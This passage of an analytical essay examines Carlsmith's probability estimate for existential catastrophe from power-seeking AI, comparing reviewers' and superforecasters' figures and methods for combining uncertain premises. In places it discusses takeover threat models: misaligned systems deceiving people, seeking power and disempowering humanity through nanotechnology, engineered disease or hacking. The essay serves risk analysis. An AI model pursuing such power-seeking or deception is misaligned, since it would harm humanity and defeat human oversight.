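The last two columns agree closely for everyone except Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because at least some reviewers got their overall figure by multiplying. Lifland wrote out the multiplication as his answer. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, also multiplied and was surprised by the result. He wrote in the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that he would have predicted something "closer to a couple percent". That intuitive answer was about five times his product, but the table shows only the product. He thought the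 long chain might have biased his estimate downwards, even if the argument does have many separate steps, and Carlsmith agreed that this was possible.

Kokotajlo chose the higher figure, 65%. He wrote in the same discussion that his real view was more pessimistic than his six numbers implied, "for reasons relating to the multiple-stage fallacy". The survey question covered worlds where all six premises are true, so the extra 21 percentage points should not include routes to catastrophe that the premises omit. They imply that he thought his conditional probabilities were too low. If his 77% for timelines is right, an overall 65% means an 84% chance of catastrophe once APS systems are possible, but his other five figures multiply to only 57%. Those five would have to average about 97%, rather than about 89%, to reach 84%.

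Carlsmith's summary of the review suggests why Kokotajlo distrusted the separate figures. Kokotajlo thought that much of the optimism about AI rests on warning shots, or is correlated with them, and that there are many ways suitable warning shots could fail to occur. Someone who believes this has a single reason to raise the probabilities of several premises at once. Kokotajlo also argued that people should give at least a little weight to pessimists' views.

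### Rough numbers from readers of the report

The survey form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked for rough probabilities for claims it described as imprecise. Open Philanthropy wanted only a "loose sense" of what reviewers thought, but preferred even a rough number to a word like "plausible". Garfinkel had trouble giving one. He found the permanent disempowerment of humanity hard to picture, and asked whether it would cover the world in Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, where emulated human minds run the economy. Carlsmith replied that this would depend on whether the emulations count as human and, if not, on how intentional the handover to them was. Reviewers who expected the same future could therefore give different probabilities.

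The reviewers also gave their figures after reading Carlsmith's. Of the nine who used all six premises, four matched his 80% for the incentives premise, and Leopold Aschenbrenner matched his figures for the second, third and fourth premises. Some of these matches could be coincidence, since people like round numbers, and some must reflect real agreement. But one reader who tried the exercise in the comments said they had "hopelessly anchored on almost everything in the report". That reader reached about 50%, having expected 65–85%, and joked that one espresso more or less that morning might have changed the answer. If the reviewers anchored similarly, the table understates how much they disagree.

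The reviewers were also not a representative sample of experts, so an average of the last column would mean very little. Open Philanthropy approached some of them because it expected them to disagree with the report in one direction or the other. It invited others to see how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react, and it did not prioritize mainstream machine learning researchers.

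### High totals from the failure chain

Soares and Lifland both thought Carlsmith's layout pushed estimates down, but both got high totals from it. Someone who thinks each failure in the chain is likely can still reach a high total.

Lifland's case is the easier to analyse because he gave the premises on timelines and catastrophe the same probabilities as Carlsmith. His higher figures for the other four premises make the overall probability nearly six times Carlsmith's. The changes to alignment difficulty and disempowerment each roughly double it, while the change to high-impact failures raises it by about 40% and the change to incentives by about 12%. He gave a probability of 35–40% to any existential catastrophe caused by AI, including ones that do not fit the six premises.

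Soares's two totals suggest how much the number of steps matters to someone on guard against the fallacy. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he chose the six figures behind his 69% off the cuff, to the nearest 5%. With three premises, he got 77%. Splitting one premise in two accounts for only about half of the gap. The other half comes from alignment difficulty, which he put at 95% in the short version and 90% in the long one. The long version makes this premise conditional on strong incentives, but Soares thought strong incentives were certain, so the two figures should have been equal. Rounding could explain the difference.

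Three extra steps therefore lowered Soares's total by about a tenth, and perhaps half of that drop had nothing to do with the number of steps. If he had given every premise a 50% chance, the extra steps would have cut the total by a factor of eight. His estimated chance of avoiding catastrophe changed proportionally more, rising from 23% to 31%. He also knew about the fallacy and expected to find it in his own numbers, so a less wary reader's total might fall further.

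According to another comment on the reviews, giving a premise 100% should be no more controversial than leaving it out of the argument, because the two have the same effect. Someone could add dozens of near-certain steps, such as that no cosmic accident destroys the universe first. If forecasters give each one only 99% out of modesty, ten of them lower the final probability by about a tenth.

### What the reviewers disagreed about

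Soares gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith on all three premises of the three-premise version: 85% against 65% on timelines, 95% against 35% on alignment difficulty, and 95% against 20% on whether deployed misaligned systems would cause an existential catastrophe. They differed most on the last of these, and that difference alone multiplies the total by almost five. It depends largely on whether people would get a warning shot and how they would respond.

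Soares expected few warning shots because he thought small improvements in the quality of a system's thinking can produce sudden jumps in what it can do. In his view, a system that gets 90% of the way to designing a working nanomachine does not have 90% of the nanomachine's impact. Carlsmith was doubtful because the first powered planes flew only hundreds of feet in 1903, and it took time to extend their range to the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic. The sharp line between flying and not flying therefore did not mean a sudden jump in usefulness. Soares answered that a nearly finished design would let people do many impressive things but not "90%-save the world".

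Carlsmith was more persuaded by another comparison. Soares said he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he could not do with a million hours by six-year-olds. A commenter pointed out that 200,000 hours, about 23 years, is enough for a six-year-old to grow up and learn to program, which leaves 800,000 hours of skilled work. The commenter was joking, but a system that improves slowly would give people time to notice what it was becoming.

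Carlsmith and Soares also disagreed about what a takeover would require. Carlsmith found takeover scenarios much harder to imagine without nanotechnology, engineered diseases or unlimited hacking ability, for instance if an AI had to rely on persuasion or on seizing conventional weapons. Soares thought the more exotic abilities would be available and easily sufficient. Aschenbrenner, who put the probability of disempowerment at 20%, expected people to correct misaligned systems fairly easily unless capabilities grew explosively or many systems jointly deceived people for a long time. He was counting on competition between AI systems, better cybersecurity and control over computing power.

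Much of the disagreement about alignment concerned time. Carlsmith expected long delays between developing a system and using it on a large scale, as happened with electricity and self-driving cars. He did not think the military would put the first advanced AI it acquired in charge of nuclear weapons. But he expected these delays to come from bureaucracy, regulation and fear of new technology, not from general caution about extinction. Soares thought that once AI could contribute much to AI research, the final stage might last three months or three years, but that its length mattered far less than how well prepared people were when it began. The reader who reached 50% doubted that delays before deployment would help at all, because programmers run their software hundreds of times before they release it, and a sufficiently dangerous system could do its damage in the first test.

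Soares and Carlsmith also read the evidence from evolution differently. Soares observed that natural selection shaped people to reproduce, but they invented condoms. He took this as a sign that training often fails to produce the intended goals. Carlsmith did not think this was strong evidence about developers who are trying to avoid that failure. One commenter thought this question was a major source of disagreement about AI risk in general, and could not see how anyone could be 95% sure of the answer for systems that nobody yet knew how to build. A second commenter thought it mattered less than whether people could specify good goals at all and whether the world could coordinate.

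On coordination, the two men returned to the competence of institutions. Soares asked why governments would restrain AI, which has enormous business interests behind it, when they could not stop risky virus research that only a handful of academics defended. Carlsmith found the example "fairly compelling", but replied that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl provoked a strong public reaction even though they were far smaller disasters than the pandemic. Neither precedent fits AI well. Countries that gave up nuclear power could burn coal or gas instead, but there may be no substitute for advanced AI. On the other hand, people might react more strongly to an AI they see planning against them than they did to a virus, which cannot plan.

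The reviewers' answers to these questions tend to be correlated. Among the named reviewers, Soares, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Neel Nanda gave the highest figures for alignment difficulty, and all four also gave figures well above Carlsmith's for disempowerment. Thorstad and Garfinkel gave the lowest figures for alignment difficulty and were below Carlsmith on disempowerment. With so few reviewers this is only suggestive, but it fits Carlsmith's idea that a general outlook, such as trust in Yudkowsky's view of AI, can link a person's estimates for premises that are otherwise largely unrelated.

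Carlsmith predicted in 2021 that his critics would dispute his premises more than his method. Judging roughly by Kokotajlo's numbers, he was largely right. Replacing Carlsmith's six probabilities with Kokotajlo's raises their product from 5% to 44%, a factor of about eight and a half. Kokotajlo distrusted the product and raised his estimate from 44% to 65%, a factor of about one and a half.

The reviewers' reasons for their figures mostly concern AI and institutions. These reasons count against a possible objection from Soares that the test assumes what it is meant to show. He could argue that if the layout leads people to choose middling figures, its effect will appear as a disagreement about premises. A planned summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, posted under Soares's review, lists three disagreements about AI and one about the form of the argument. According to the summary, his objections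 on timelines and alignment difficulty are hard to turn into specific disagreements with the report because he reasoned so differently.

### Kokotajlo's check by date

Kokotajlo had also tried to show that 5% was too low without using the six premises. In the discussion of the 2021 draft, he proposed a "sanity check" based on an earlier date:

- There is at least an X% chance that people build APS systems by 2035. His own X was 60. He thought anything under 30 was unreasonable and assumed Carlsmith would accept at least 10.
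- If that happens, the chance of existential catastrophe is about 50%.
- The chance of catastrophe from systems built by 2035 is therefore at least half of X, which is 5% even when X is 10.
- The chance by 2070 must be considerably higher, because it includes the later years too.

The arithmetic is sound, and the check is useful because the probability that something happens by a given date cannot fall as that date gets later. Carlsmith agreed that estimates for different dates could help test consistency, but he rejected the 50%. His figures give about an 8% chance of catastrophe once APS systems are possible. If early arrival were no more dangerous than late arrival, an X of 10 would therefore imply a chance of catastrophe below 1% by 2035.

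Kokotajlo argued that APS systems would be much more dangerous if they arrived early. He expected few or no warning shots, faster growth in capabilities, and less time for prominent people to take the risk seriously. He also expected institutions to be about as competent as they had been during the coronavirus pandemic. He conceded that an AI system's willingness to deceive or disempower people does not depend on the date. Carlsmith was less sure that early APS systems would imply fast progress afterwards. Even if simply making systems larger had produced the first ones, he did not think developers could necessarily scale them up quickly to superhuman performance on almost any task.

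Kokotajlo also challenged Carlsmith's estimate of about a 10% chance (0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40) that APS systems would disempower nearly everyone if they were possible and people had strong incentives to build them. He wrote that similar reasoning would have put the chance of a nuclear winter below 10%, since one could have argued that countries would not build enough weapons, would guard against accidents, and would step back after a first explosion. He thought the real chance had been higher and that the world had been lucky.

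Carlsmith replied that the comparison omits one of his main reasons for hope, that alignment may not be very hard. He also argued that, unlike most AI systems, nuclear weapons exist to destroy things, and that threats of mutual destruction create dangers that many uses of AI would not. A large nuclear war also might not put enough smoke into the atmosphere to cause a nuclear winter, and it would have to do much more damage to end human control permanently. He accepted that the history of nuclear weapons, climate change and laboratory accidents shows that people may keep using dangerous technology after clear warnings.

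The check reduces the dispute between Carlsmith and Kokotajlo to one conditional probability, which makes their disagreement easier to see, but it does not refute Carlsmith's 5%. It becomes more informative as 2035 approaches and X rises. If X were 90, Kokotajlo's 50% would give a 45% chance of catastrophe from systems built by 2035, and Carlsmith's 8% would give about 7%, which is more than his original total for 2070.

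### The superforecasters' 1% and 0.2%

The philanthropic FTX Future Fund started the superforecaster project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after the cryptocurrency company FTX collapsed. The 21 reviewers first made forecasts on their own. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where superforecasters could challenge each other and revise their answers, and others joined in. It reopened the questions for a last round in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's latest forecasts. Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

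| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Running product of the superforecasters' medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 42% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 0.2% |
| **Stated overall** | **5%** | **1%** | |

The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that the world would have powerful systems that are hard to align. The product of the first three premises is 42% for them and 21% for him. But the probability they gave to the last three, on which those systems go on to ruin the world, was about one-fiftieth of his. Reluctance to give extreme probabilities can't explain their low total, which depends heavily on their 5% for disempowerment.

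Their stated 1% is about five times the product of their medians. Such a gap can arise even when everyone reasons consistently. Suppose three people estimate two premises. Ann gives them 90% and 20%, Ben gives them 20% and 90%, and Cat gives both 30%. Everyone multiplies correctly, so their totals are 18%, 18% and 9%, with a median of 18%. But the median for each premise is 30%, and multiplying those medians gives 9%, half the median total, because only Cat holds the median view on both premises.

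The gap could also come from individual forecasters whose direct estimates were higher than their products, as Garfinkel's was. Good Judgment asked the forecasters whether their products differed significantly from the probabilities they would have given directly, and if so in which direction. The question, which the earlier reviewers had not received, explained the multi-stage fallacy and mentioned Soares. Carlsmith's post quotes it but does not tally the answers.

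If the 1% is right, at least one premise figure has to change. Disempowerment, for example, would have to rise from 5% to about 24% if the other medians stayed the same. If the product is right, the direct estimate is too high, perhaps because people find it hard to distinguish between probabilities as small as 1% and 0.2%. Some of the individual small figures were also imprecise. Carlsmith changed one forecaster's entries from ".01%" to answers such as "less than .5%", "<.5% or 5%" and no answer, because he thought the written review supported those instead.

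The superforecasters also answered questions with fewer steps. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40% and, if it arrives by then, the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, more than ten times the product for the six premises. Much of the difference may come from the extra 130 years and the different definitions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of using fewer steps. Carlsmith wondered whether the definitions justified such a large gap between 40% for AGI and 80% for APS systems.

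### Why Carlsmith moved only a little

Carlsmith lowered his confidence in his own view only a little. He found the forecasters' written arguments unpersuasive, and without persuasive arguments he was unsure how far to trust their numbers, especially on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He also already knew that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did. He was even less inclined to defer to them on the last premise, because whether disempowerment by AI would be an existential catastrophe is largely an ethical question.

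Carlsmith still thought he was obliged to update. If higher forecasts would have made him more worried, lower ones had to make him less worried, or his original estimate did not properly reflect what he expected to learn. The size of the update depends on how surprising the forecasts are. For example, someone at 10% might think there is a 70% chance that the superforecasters will come in lower, and expect to move to 15% if they do not. Lower forecasts must then bring that person down to about 8%, so that the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities, average 10%. Carlsmith had made no prediction beforehand, but thought he would have considered lower numbers more likely.

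His reasons for resisting are reasonable, but he weakened one of them himself. He wrote that much of forecasting is deciding how much weight to give each consideration, and that successful forecasters may have their greatest advantage there. That skill would not necessarily show in their written arguments, so the fact that he found those arguments unpersuasive is only limited evidence against the numbers.

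People disagree this widely even when they aren't using Carlsmith's premises. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were concerned about AI and people who were sceptical, and asked them to find questions that would settle their differences by 2030. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, the groups were about 20 percentage points apart on existential catastrophe by 2100, and neither moved much towards the other. The institute expected one of their best questions to close the gap by only about one point. The groups were closer on severe harm to humanity from AI over the next thousand years, with medians of 30% and 40%. This suggests they disagreed more about when the danger will come and what form it will take than about whether AI is dangerous.

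### Premises that events have tested

Most of Carlsmith's premises concern events that have not happened, but there is a good deal of evidence about timelines and incentives. In 2025, commenters on the forum LessWrong argued about the 80% probability Carlsmith gave to strong incentives, and Yudkowsky acknowledged misdescribing that premise as being about any attempt to build agentic AI.

The commenter who corrected him thought about 90% would be fair, and a third participant immediately offered to bet against such a low number. The third participant proposed counting more than $1 billion a year of spending towards the goal as a strong incentive, and had trouble imagining any definition that people had not already met. The commenter replied that he meant much more than $1 billion, and that he was confident people would immediately pay over $50 billion for a strong APS system. He was less sure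 about the incentive once such systems become feasible, because by then a different kind of AI that narrowly misses the definition might be more competitive. On reflection, he thought 95% might be closer.

This supports Carlsmith's wording more than his estimate. In the world the commenter described, people have built extremely capable AI that fails one clause of the definition, but that doesn't obviously make them safer. The commenter agreed that the report suffers from the multi-stage fallacy, and thought AI could easily take over even if there were no strong incentives to build APS systems. So some of the 20% that Carlsmith subtracted at this step covers routes to takeover that his argument omits.

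By late 2026 the timelines premise also looks much more likely than 65%. Companies sell AI agents that plan and carry out long pieces of work, and some systems now rival the forecasters who reviewed the report. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes a benchmark that scores predictions once the answers are known. Seventeen AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on its preliminary leaderboard for questions drawn from datasets, and one AI system outranked them on questions from prediction markets. Accurate forecasting is useful for strategy, one of Carlsmith's examples of a task that brings power. Forecasting well does not show that a system uses a model of power when it pursues its own objectives, so someone could still dispute whether today's systems fully count as APS systems. But the premise allows until 2070, and there is little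 reason left to think that APS systems will take another 44 years.

Setting both premises to 100% and keeping Carlsmith's other four figures gives 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%. This matches the figure of over 10% that he adopted in 2022 only by coincidence, since he reached that figure mainly by raising his probabilities for the second to fifth premises. The table shows the same change applied to other people's figures.

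| Whose figures | Original product | With premises 1 and 2 certain |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (medians) | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | 8% |
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 10% |
| Wallace | 1.7% | 21% |
| Nanda | 9% | 28% |
| Lifland | 30% | 51% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 63% |

Granting the two premises changes the philosopher David Wallace's estimate most. His total was low in 2021 mainly because he gave the timelines premise only 10%, though it made him look like one of the optimists. The superforecasters' estimates hardly change, because their optimism was about what happens after the technology arrives. Granting the premises therefore does not bring the estimates together, and the largest disagreements are now about steps on which events have provided far less evidence.

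The recalculated figures are only a first approximation, because the later probabilities should also depend on how and when the systems arrive. Carlsmith chose his 40% for alignment difficulty while allowing for any arrival date up to 2070. If Kokotajlo is right that early arrival leaves too little time to prepare, that figure and the ones after it should rise. Wallace expected safety for a different reason: he suspected that people would need to understand an AI's goals to build an APS system at all. If developers build one without much of that understanding, his 30% for alignment difficulty is also too low.

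## Reading both estimates from one model

Soares wanted people to give conjunctive accounts of both catastrophe and survival, and then make the two agree. Neither he nor Carlsmith did this in their published exchange, but it can be done with a table. The table has a row for every combination of the facts that both outcomes depend on. Each row gives the probability of that combination and the chance of survival if that combination holds. Multiplying the two figures in each row and adding up the results gives the overall chance of survival. The rest is the chance of catastrophe, so the two estimates always add up to 100%.

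### Eight combinations

Soares's three requirements can serve as the facts: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research culture. The table uses his sample probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% and treats them as independent. The survival chances are illustrative and come from neither man.

| Enough time | Easy alignment | Competent research | Probability | Survival, moderate view | Survival, forgiving view | Survival, strict view |
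|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 22.5% | 95% | 99% | 95% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 15% | 70% | 97% | 0% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 7.5% | 70% | 97% | 0% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 22.5% | 70% | 97% | 0% |
| Yes | No | No | 5% | 30% | 90% | 0% |
| No | Yes | No | 15% | 30% | 90% | 0% |
| No | No | Yes | 7.5% | 30% | 90% | 0% |
| No | No | No | 5% | 5% | 60% | 0% |
| **Overall** | | | **100%** | **61%** | **94%** | **21%** |

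Exactly two of the requirements hold in 45% of cases and exactly one in 27.5%, so the moderate view works out as

0.225 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.70 + 0.275 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 61%

The forgiving view gives almost exactly Carlsmith's 95%, and the strict view gives slightly less than the 22.5% in Soares's example. People can therefore agree about how much time there is, how hard alignment is and how good the researchers are, and still differ by more than 70 percentage points on the probability that humanity survives, solely because they disagree about the survival columns.

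Both extreme columns are hard to defend. On the strict view, competent researchers with an easy problem and 19 years to solve it have no chance. On the forgiving view, people will probably survive even if careless researchers have to solve a hard problem in a hurry. Someone could hold the forgiving view because they expect governments to step in or doubt that AI systems could defeat humanity, but then those beliefs account for most of the estimate and should have their own columns.

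The table also shows which disagreements are worth settling first. The world with too little time but an easy problem and competent researchers has a 22.5% probability, so raising its survival chance by ten percentage points adds 2.25 points to the total. The same change in the worst world adds only half a point.

Carlsmith asked Soares for something like a survival column in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He wanted to know how Soares's pessimism would vary if take-off were slower, a decisive advantage over the rest of the world were harder to get, or there were a longer gap between the first AGI and one that could design deadly nanotechnology. He expected this to be an important source of disagreement. According to Bensinger's summary of the reply, Soares thought it "pretty open-and-shut" that such an advantage would be available. The summary gives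 no estimates for the other cases.

### Linking the three facts

The three facts may not be independent. One of Carlsmith's candidates for a common cause is that the pessimists are right about AI in general. Suppose, again as an illustration, that there is an even chance of this. If the pessimists are wrong, the chances of enough time, easy alignment and competent research are 70%, 90% and 90%. If they are right, the chances are 30%, 60% and 30%. The averages are still 50%, 75% and 60%, but each favorable fact now makes the others more likely.

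| | Independent | Linked |
|---|---|---|
| All three requirements hold | 22.5% | 31% |
| Exactly two hold | 45% | 33% |
| Exactly one holds | 27.5% | 26% |
| None holds | 5% | 10% |
| Overall survival, moderate view | 61% | 61% |
| Overall survival, forgiving view | 94% | 92% |
| Overall survival, strict view | 21% | 29% |

Linking the facts makes the best and worst worlds more likely. That raises the chance of survival on the strict view, where people survive only if everything goes right, and lowers it on the forgiving view, where the worst world is by far the most dangerous. It makes almost no difference on the moderate view. If each missing requirement lowered the chance of survival by the same amount, linking the facts would make no difference, because it doesn't change the average number of missing requirements.

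In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) makes a related argument about the four routes to survival that Cappelen and colleagues describe. He argues that if we have no reason to favour one probability over another, the chance of destruction is higher than it first appears because of how the layers of protection relate to each other.

A common cause can affect survival directly as well. Suppose the forgiving column is correct if the pessimists are wrong, and the strict column is correct if they are right. Humanity then has a 98% chance of survival in the first case and a 5% chance in the second, which averages 51%. Averaging the two columns first and then applying the result to the linked probabilities would give 61%. That figure is wrong because it gives both kinds of world equal weight in every row, even though the pessimists are much more likely to be wrong in a world where all three requirements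 hold. Carlsmith's advice to turn a linking factor into a premise works here too. Whether the pessimists are right becomes a fourth fact, and the table grows to sixteen rows.

### What each chain leaves out

A success chain uses only the top row of the table and treats survival there as certain. It therefore puts the chance of survival at 22.5%, the product of the three requirements' probabilities. On the moderate view the chance is 61%, and 40 of those percentage points come from the other seven rows, which the chain leaves out.

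A failure chain built from the same facts counts only the bottom row, where there is too little time, alignment is hard and research is incompetent. The chance of all three occurring together is 0.50 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 5%. On the moderate view the chance of catastrophe is 39%, so the chain leaves out 34 percentage points, which come from rows where at least one thing went right. The match with Carlsmith's 5% total is a coincidence, but his argument has a similar omission.

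The six rows in between have a combined probability of 72.5%. The success chain treats all of them as catastrophe, and the failure chain treats all of them as survival. A person with moderate views, whose own beliefs imply a 61% chance of survival, could therefore report 22.5% if they trusted the success chain or 95% if they trusted the failure chain.

Carlsmith's premises fit the table less neatly. Timelines and alignment difficulty are facts about the situation, but damage and disempowerment are outcomes, so they belong in the survival column. His three-premise version is in effect a four-cell table, based on whether APS systems arrive by 2070 and whether alignment is hard. He gives a 20% chance of catastrophe in the cell where both are true, and the chain includes no catastrophes from the other three.

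The most important omission is the cell where the systems arrive and alignment is not so hard, because it has a 42% probability. An 11% chance of catastrophe there would double his total. He would add only one or two points for all omitted routes, which implies a chance of at most about 5% in that cell. A critic who thinks people could easily fail even when alignment is not so hard can therefore dispute that figure instead of the whole layout.

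### Ranges instead of single figures

The table requires more numbers than a chain does, and nobody knows any of them precisely. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that analysts with so little evidence can ask experts for more than probabilities. People who have worked with Carlsmith's premises have mostly kept the probabilities but tried to show how uncertain those probabilities are.

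Carlsmith used low-end and high-end values for the premises to get a range of 0.1% to 40%. He also built a rough model that drew the values at random. This narrowed the spread of results somewhat, but he warned that the model failed to capture some kinds of correlation. He added that the possibility of a higher figure might be more worrying than the possibility of a lower one.

Random sampling narrows the spread because six independent draws are rarely all low or all high. If each premise has a 1 in 10 chance of being near its low end, all six will be near their low ends only once in a million draws. But a common cause could push them all the same way. Suppose every premise has a probability of either 32% or 86%. Six at 32% multiply to 0.1%, and six at 86% multiply to 40%, which are Carlsmith's two extremes. If each premise is equally likely to take either value, independently of the rest,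 the average product is 0.59⁶, or about 4%. If one unknown fact sets all six to the same value, with both values equally likely, the average is about 20%.

A range of 0.1% to 40% can be consistent with a central estimate of 4% or 20%, depending on how closely the premises are linked. Carlsmith's test shows how much his answer depends on his inputs, but not how likely the extremes are. He also uses the same six premises throughout, so even the 40% estimate excludes catastrophes that happen in other ways.

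*'Dissolving' AI Risk* is a more ambitious attempt. Bates, a health economist, wrote the essay for a 2022 contest under the name Froolow. Bates asked readers of three online communities to estimate the probabilities of steps adapted from Carlsmith's, without the 2070 deadline, and 42 people answered. A computer then picked one person's answer to each question at random, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Philosophers and engineers had used the same method to study why people have seen no sign of alien civilisations.

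Just over half of the simulated products were below 3%, and about one in twenty was above 50%. Bates therefore concluded that people probably live in a low-risk world and gave a headline figure of 1.6%. This is the geometric mean of the odds, an average that very small probabilities can pull down far. The ordinary average of the simulations was about 9.6%.

The ordinary average is the better guide to how likely a catastrophe is. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the overall risk is 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. Bates thought the choice of average mattered less than looking at the whole distribution.

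Spreading out the inputs doesn't lower the ordinary average of the products if the draws are independent. Suppose each of two steps is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four are below 10%, but their average is 25%, the same as if each step had a probability of 50%. Most of the simulated worlds look safe because one low probability is enough to make the product small. If the two steps were requirements for *survival*, the same calculation would make most worlds look doomed. So Soares's complaint about which outcome is treated as the conjunction also applies to Bates's method.

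The random mixing also ignores how one person's answers are related. One commenter imagined a forecaster who gives every step 10% and another who gives every step 99%. Multiplying each forecaster's own answers gives an average of 47%, but mixing their answers lowers the average to about 3%. In reply to a similar objection, Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers and got an average of about 17%, nearly twice the 9.6% from the mixed answers. Bates thought an error of this size was acceptable when the estimates were already uncertain by a factor of ten.

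Mixing might be an improvement if the links only reflected some people's general pessimism. But if they reflect a consistent view of how AI will develop, mixing replaces 42 considered views with thousands that nobody holds. Bates acknowledged this problem, and also acknowledged that the model covers only one AGI, so it leaves out Lifland's concern about many developers.

Bates found that simulations with risks below 3% differed from those above 35% especially on whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to take over. This may be the most useful result, because it suggests where to look for evidence. Respondents who called themselves experts gave people about a 1 in 4 chance of stopping such a system, while the others gave roughly even odds. The finding agrees with the table of reviewers' estimates, where disempowerment accounts for much of the disagreement.

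### Forecasting every combination

Forecasters have also filled in a table much like the one above. In McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, about events that would change their minds about the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions and chose four of the most informative for a final exercise:

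- By 2030, AI systems stop large numbers of people from using their money, voting or moving freely.
- By 2030, experts think that small groups will be able to make a pathogen that could threaten human extinction.
- By 2050, AI systems cause over a million deaths that no human intended, and the world's response does little to prevent a repeat.
- By 2050, developers have to shut down an expensive AI system because it is seeking power.

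Four events can each occur or not, which gives sixteen combinations. Seven superforecasters, all sceptical about the risk, gave each combination a probability and estimated the chance of extinction under that combination. The sixteen probabilities had to add up to 100%, and the form showed each forecaster the overall risk that their answers implied.

That risk averaged 0.94%, compared with 0.25% in a survey of the same group several months earlier. Five of the seven had not changed their estimates. One had raised theirs from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether these two had reacted to the intervening news or to the exercise. With only seven people, the rise is weak evidence that working through combinations makes sceptics more worried.

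The answers for individual combinations are more revealing. If all four events happened, the forecasters put the risk of extinction at only about 10%, nearly 11 times their average. They gave a 2.8% chance that dangerous pathogens would become feasible and AI would cause mass deaths without an effective response, and in that case they put the risk of extinction at 6%. As in the forgiving view in the table, they expected humanity to survive even when a great deal had gone wrong. A failure chain would have shown this less clearly, because it doesn't include the chance of survival after only some of the bad events.

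The method makes people keep their answers consistent and lets them count a catastrophe without requiring every warning sign to come first. But the four events are mostly signs of danger rather than conditions for survival, and they need not cause what follows. The forecasts also cover only extinction, so a permanent loss of control that left people alive would not count. Most importantly for this dispute, the researchers gave the sixteen combinations only to the sceptics. A separate group of concerned experts put the risk of extinction at 17% on average, and giving them the same exercise might show whether they expect more warning signs or expect humanity to cope less well with them.

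Such a table is also hard to fill in, because each new event doubles the number of combinations. Carlsmith's six premises would need 64, and Soares's sixteen requirements would need 65,536. Anyone using the method therefore has to pick the few facts that matter most, and two people who pick different facts may still get different answers.

### Checks for a reader's own estimate

Readers who don't want to fill in a table can still test their numbers in several ways. One is to write down a direct estimate of the overall risk *before* multiplying anything, since the product is hard to ignore once you have seen it. A gap between the direct estimate and the product doesn't show which is wrong, and small gaps mean little. A difference between 5% and 30% would need an explanation, but Carlsmith's own estimate varied so much with his mood that he could hardly worry about a difference between 5% and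 7%.

Merging two premises tests whether the estimate for the later one properly accounts for the earlier one. Carlsmith's figures of 65% for high-impact failures and 40% for disempowerment multiply to 26%. A reader who accepts both can ask how likely AI systems are to disempower nearly everyone if alignment is hard and people have strong incentives to build them, without mentioning the trillion dollars of damage. If the answer is 40% instead of 26%, one of the two figures is too low. Keeping the 65% would mean raising the other to about 62%. Bates tried merging steps in the survey data and found fewer worlds with very low risk, although the headline figure hardly changed.

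Readers can also test their estimates by splitting a premise and checking whether the total falls. Disempowerment, for example, requires that people fail to fix the problem after the first serious damage, and that the AI systems then succeed in taking control. Someone who gave the whole premise 40% would need two figures that multiply to about 40%, such as 80% and 50%. Someone who gives each part 50% has lowered the estimate for the premise to 25% without learning anything about AI. The same test works on a requirement for survival.

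The most demanding check is to estimate the opposite outcome by describing particular ways that humanity could survive and estimating them separately, not by subtracting the first answer from 100%. Even one row of the table can then reveal a contradiction, because the overall chance of survival can't be lower than that row's contribution. McCaslin and colleagues used the same rule to check forecasts of extinction, and found that forecasters often broke it at first. Suppose someone gives humanity a 10% chance of survival overall, but accepts the 22.5% probability of a world with little time, an easy problem and competent researchers, and thinks people would survive there 60% of the time. That world alone contributes 13.5%, so at least one of the three figures has to change.
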